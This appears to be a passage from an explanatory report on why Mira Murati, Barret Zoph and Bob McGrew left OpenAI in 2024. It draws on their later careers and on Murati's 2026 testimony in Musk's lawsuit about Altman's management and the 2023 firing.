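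The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This gives it far more legal power than the December proposal would have. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, noted that under that proposal the nonprofit would have been a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. But when the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so nonprofit control depends on nearly the same people overseeing themselves. OpenAI promised only that one more Foundation director would leave the company's board within a year.

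Altman still had no equity in October 2026, when he explained why to Vanity Fair (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Brockman, by contrast, disclosed in court in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion (AP, 2026, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*). At the $852 billion valuation given in the AP article, the 7% that Bloomberg had reported for Altman would have been worth about $60 billion, ignoring dilution.

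Altman has other financial interests in OpenAI's business. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a court document that listed more than $2 billion of his holdings in companies that have dealt with OpenAI. Musk and state attorneys general accused him of self-dealing, and he also faced a congressional investigation. His position could still change if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The company said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

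Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in August 2024, outlasted the restructuring plan he had hoped to stop. He alleged that they broke contractual promises by putting profit ahead of the public good, and he eventually sought $150 billion in damages. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure and left after failing to win majority ownership and full control. In May 2026 a nine-member federal jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Because the jury decided the case on the time limit, its verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. The lawsuit is relevant to the resignations mainly because Murati testified under oath about Altman's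 conduct.

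## What the three did and said afterwards, October 2024 to December 2026

Murati was running a competitor to OpenAI by the time the jury heard her testimony. She launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, less than five months after resigning, and hired many of its first employees from OpenAI. Zoph became chief technology officer, and Schulman, who had spent about six months at Anthropic, became chief scientist. Another founder, Lilian Weng, had run OpenAI's safety systems team until late 2024. McGrew became an adviser. All three people who resigned on 25 September were soon working together again, so they probably didn't leave OpenAI because of a quarrel with one another.

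### A safety lab or a competitor

The lab had plenty of experience in making models safe, since Schulman and Weng were among its founders, but its launch announcement put safety after the aim of building AI that more people could understand and adapt to their own needs, and that would work alongside them. On safety, Murati and her colleagues promised to prevent misuse of their released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, to share their methods for building safe systems, and to publish code and data that outside researchers could use. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the announcement did not set a level of danger at which the lab would hold a model back.

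The lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a paid service that lets researchers and companies retrain open models on their own data while the lab runs the computers. It directly serves the aim of adaptable AI, but a known risk is that retraining can weaken the safeguards a model's developer built in.

On 15 July 2026 the lab released its own model, Inkling (Wheatley 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 41 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. It is open-weights, meaning that anyone can download those numbers, run the model on their own machines and change it. Outside researchers can therefore study it in far more depth than they could study GPT-4o or o1, as the lab had promised. But the lab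 can't recall weights that people have downloaded or see what they do with them, which makes its promise to prevent misuse much harder to keep.

None of this looks like the work of someone who left OpenAI because it was releasing models too readily. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the stated plan of selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, whereas Murati was selling a service within eight months. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab take safety seriously, but the company is less a safety lab than a competitor with a different product idea.

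Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, before it had a product. In 2026 it discussed raising at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with its existing investor Accel in talks to lead the round, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. By September it was discussing raising $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from the chipmaker Nvidia, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

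In November, the lab was still preparing a $5 billion round at the same valuation, according to Стаценко (2026), *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automated news brief, adds that earlier talks at $50 billion had failed and that the lab had just announced a second model, Inkling 2 Small, and would release its weights the following week. Nobody appears to have checked the brief before publication, so those details need better support.

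Statsenko also reported that a third of the lab's team had left, some of them for Meta. That is a heavy loss for a company less than two years old, and Altman had no part in running the lab. AI researchers with Zoph's or Murati's record can easily raise money or change employers, so their departures from OpenAI need less explaining than they would in most industries.

### Zoph returns to OpenAI, McGrew turns to factories

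Zoph stayed at the lab for less than a year. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the lab had parted ways with him and that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. Within about an hour Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said Zoph was returning to the company, along with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, two more of the lab's founders.

People close to the lab anonymously told reporters that it had dismissed Zoph over his conduct. Simo said the hires had been in the works for several weeks. She told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the lab's concerns about him. These accounts differ on Zoph's conduct, but they could both be right about the order of events, since an employer can dismiss someone who is already thinking of leaving. OpenAI soon put him in charge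 of its effort to sell AI to businesses.

Zoph's return is the best evidence so far about why he left in 2024, and it counts heavily against the safety explanation. A researcher who had resigned because OpenAI neglected the risks of its models would be unlikely to return sixteen months later, under the same chief executive, to help sell its models. His return also suggests that his fight with Zaremba over compute, and any quarrel he had with Altman, had not done lasting damage. His circumstances had changed by then, and because he was losing his job, he may have overlooked what he had disliked about OpenAI. But the reason he gave in his farewell note, that he was looking for opportunities elsewhere, now seems fairly accurate.

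McGrew has been much less visible. Besides advising Murati's lab, he was reportedly raising money in early 2026 for Arda, a start-up that applies AI to manufacturing. The wait of more than a year before he had a new company of his own fits the break he said he wanted. His choice of manufacturing suggests, though only weakly, that the safety of frontier models was not his main worry.

### Murati's complaints of September 2022

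Musk's lawyers obtained Murati's documents and questioned her under oath, so far more is now on record about her dealings with Altman. The earliest document, dated 30 September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, lists complaints about Altman's management. According to Field, she apparently gave it to him directly, which supports what she told staff in 2024, that she had raised her criticisms with him first.

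Murati wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". She complained that OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything quickly because priorities and people kept moving. She objected to hearing Altman's concerns from others, which she said undermined the company's leadership. He would tell her that a team was too slow or that someone was failing, and in the same conversation admit that he didn't know what was going on. She wanted him to "get informed" by coming to her first and asking for detailed reviews.

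In another complaint, Murati wrote that the target OpenAI talked about most was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman didn't mind how the company reached it. She put this next to the remark that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI". She seems to have wanted a better product business, built around what users needed, rather than a smaller one, and she later tried to build something close to that herself.

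The list reads as if it were written by an overstretched manager whose boss keeps bypassing her. It documents how a power struggle could have begun, and gives some support to the burnout explanation. Murati doesn't raise the dangers of OpenAI's models in the parts that Field quotes. She stayed two more years after writing the list, so these grievances alone can't have been enough to make her leave.

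### Her testimony in May 2026

On 6 May 2026 the court in Oakland played a video of Murati's deposition. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026, Reuters). She agreed that he had set executives against one another and undermined her as chief technology officer. Asked whether she had found him candid and honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

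Her most specific example involved the deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, whose account didn't match Altman's. She sent the model through the board to be safe. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no.

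The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced that model in November 2023, so the episode took place at least ten months before she resigned and did not involve GPT-4o or o1.

Murati's evidence shows that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts, but not that Altman knew his was wrong. He could have misunderstood or misremembered what the lawyers told him. Even if he did, the model got its safety review only because Murati no longer took him at his word.

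Murati did not call that a safety complaint, though someone reasonably could. She testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". In the Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said her issue was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos".

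(One account has a different culprit. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) has Murati recalling Musk "creating chaos" among the executives. This is almost certainly a slip. Reuters attributes the chaos to Altman, Business Insider quotes her using his first name, and Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, the year she joined the company.)

Murati's denial that safety was the issue deserves more weight than the usual denial from a former executive, because she was under oath and runs a competitor that would gain if the public thought OpenAI careless. An accusation about safety would also have hurt Altman more than a complaint about his management, and she already had an example to cite. But she had been responsible for safety at OpenAI herself, so the accusation would have reflected badly on her too.

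The denial also covers her criticism of Altman, which is not quite the same as her reasons for resigning. Neither Reuters nor The Verge reports any testimony about why she left. Musk's lawyers were trying to show that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and a chief technology officer who had resigned over either would have been a strong witness for them. They apparently got no such statement from her, which is weak evidence that she had none to give, though the jury saw a recording and not a live examination.

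### Her part in the 2023 firing

The trial also produced a much less flattering account of Murati's conduct when the board fired Altman. Toner, the former director, testified that concerns raised by Murati and Sutskever had added materially to the board's own. Field writes that, by some accounts, Murati had given Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's earlier career, and that he used such material in a 52-page memo to the directors. Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

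Toner complained that Murati then disowned the result. Murati had told the directors that she wouldn't serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati failed to see, "either willfully or not", that her own support would have legitimised it. She said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and didn't realise that "she was the wind". Murati also seemed to her "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had helped bring the firing about.

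The messages shown at the trial support part of this. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, starting on the Sunday evening. She told him that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you" and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". In the texts that Field quotes, she does not tell Altman that some of those reasons had come from her. She wrote to Nadella that it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

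Murati's explanation is consistent with these messages. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A person can complain to the board about a chief executive and still not want him fired on a Friday afternoon with no plan for the following week. Toner had lost her board seat in the aftermath and had reason to resent Murati, whose support might have saved it.

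The trial didn't resolve who first approached whom, which Murati and the New York Times had differed on in 2024, but it showed that her role was larger than her public support for Altman had suggested. If Altman learned the extent of her role only after his return, their working relationship in 2024 would have been difficult, even though they spoke politely of each other.

### Altman's answers

Altman testified six days after the court played the video. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him one by one about accusations by former colleagues, including Murati. Altman tended to ask which testimony Molo meant or to say he was unaware of an allegation, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. When Molo said that business associates had repeatedly called him a liar, Altman replied, "I've heard people say that."

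Altman was more forthcoming about the firing. He said there had been "misunderstandings", that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and that the affair was an "incredible betrayal", as Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco reported in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. None of the reports includes his response to Murati's account of their conversation about the deployment safety board, so they give only her side of it.

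Altman applied the word "betrayal" to the events of 2023, not to Murati by name. But his use of such a strong word two and a half years later makes the anonymous reports that he considered her disloyal somewhat easier to believe.

### Doubts about Altman and AGI

Murati described her concerns as purely managerial, but in 2025 the journalist Karen Hao reported that Murati had said, before Altman's firing, that she wasn't comfortable with him leading the way to artificial general intelligence. This is a second-hand account of a private remark, so it is weaker evidence than her sworn testimony. The two needn't conflict, though. If Murati couldn't rely on what Altman told her about a routine safety review, she had an obvious reason to doubt him with something far more dangerous. Her doubt would then have been mainly about his reliability, and less about the risks of AI.

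Murati came closest to saying something similar publicly in June 2026, at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco, her first public appearance in 18 months. She argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*) and also previewed her lab's "interaction models". According to 凤凰网科技, citing Bloomberg's report, she said that however chaotic the firing looked, she had known at each point that she had to provide continuity and stability and get the team back to work.

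Her two positions are in tension. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, which was about as strong a structural check as any AI company had, and in November 2023 Murati helped defeat the board's attempt to use that power. She may have concluded from that weekend that a check which nearly destroys the company is badly designed, or she may have come to regret the outcome.
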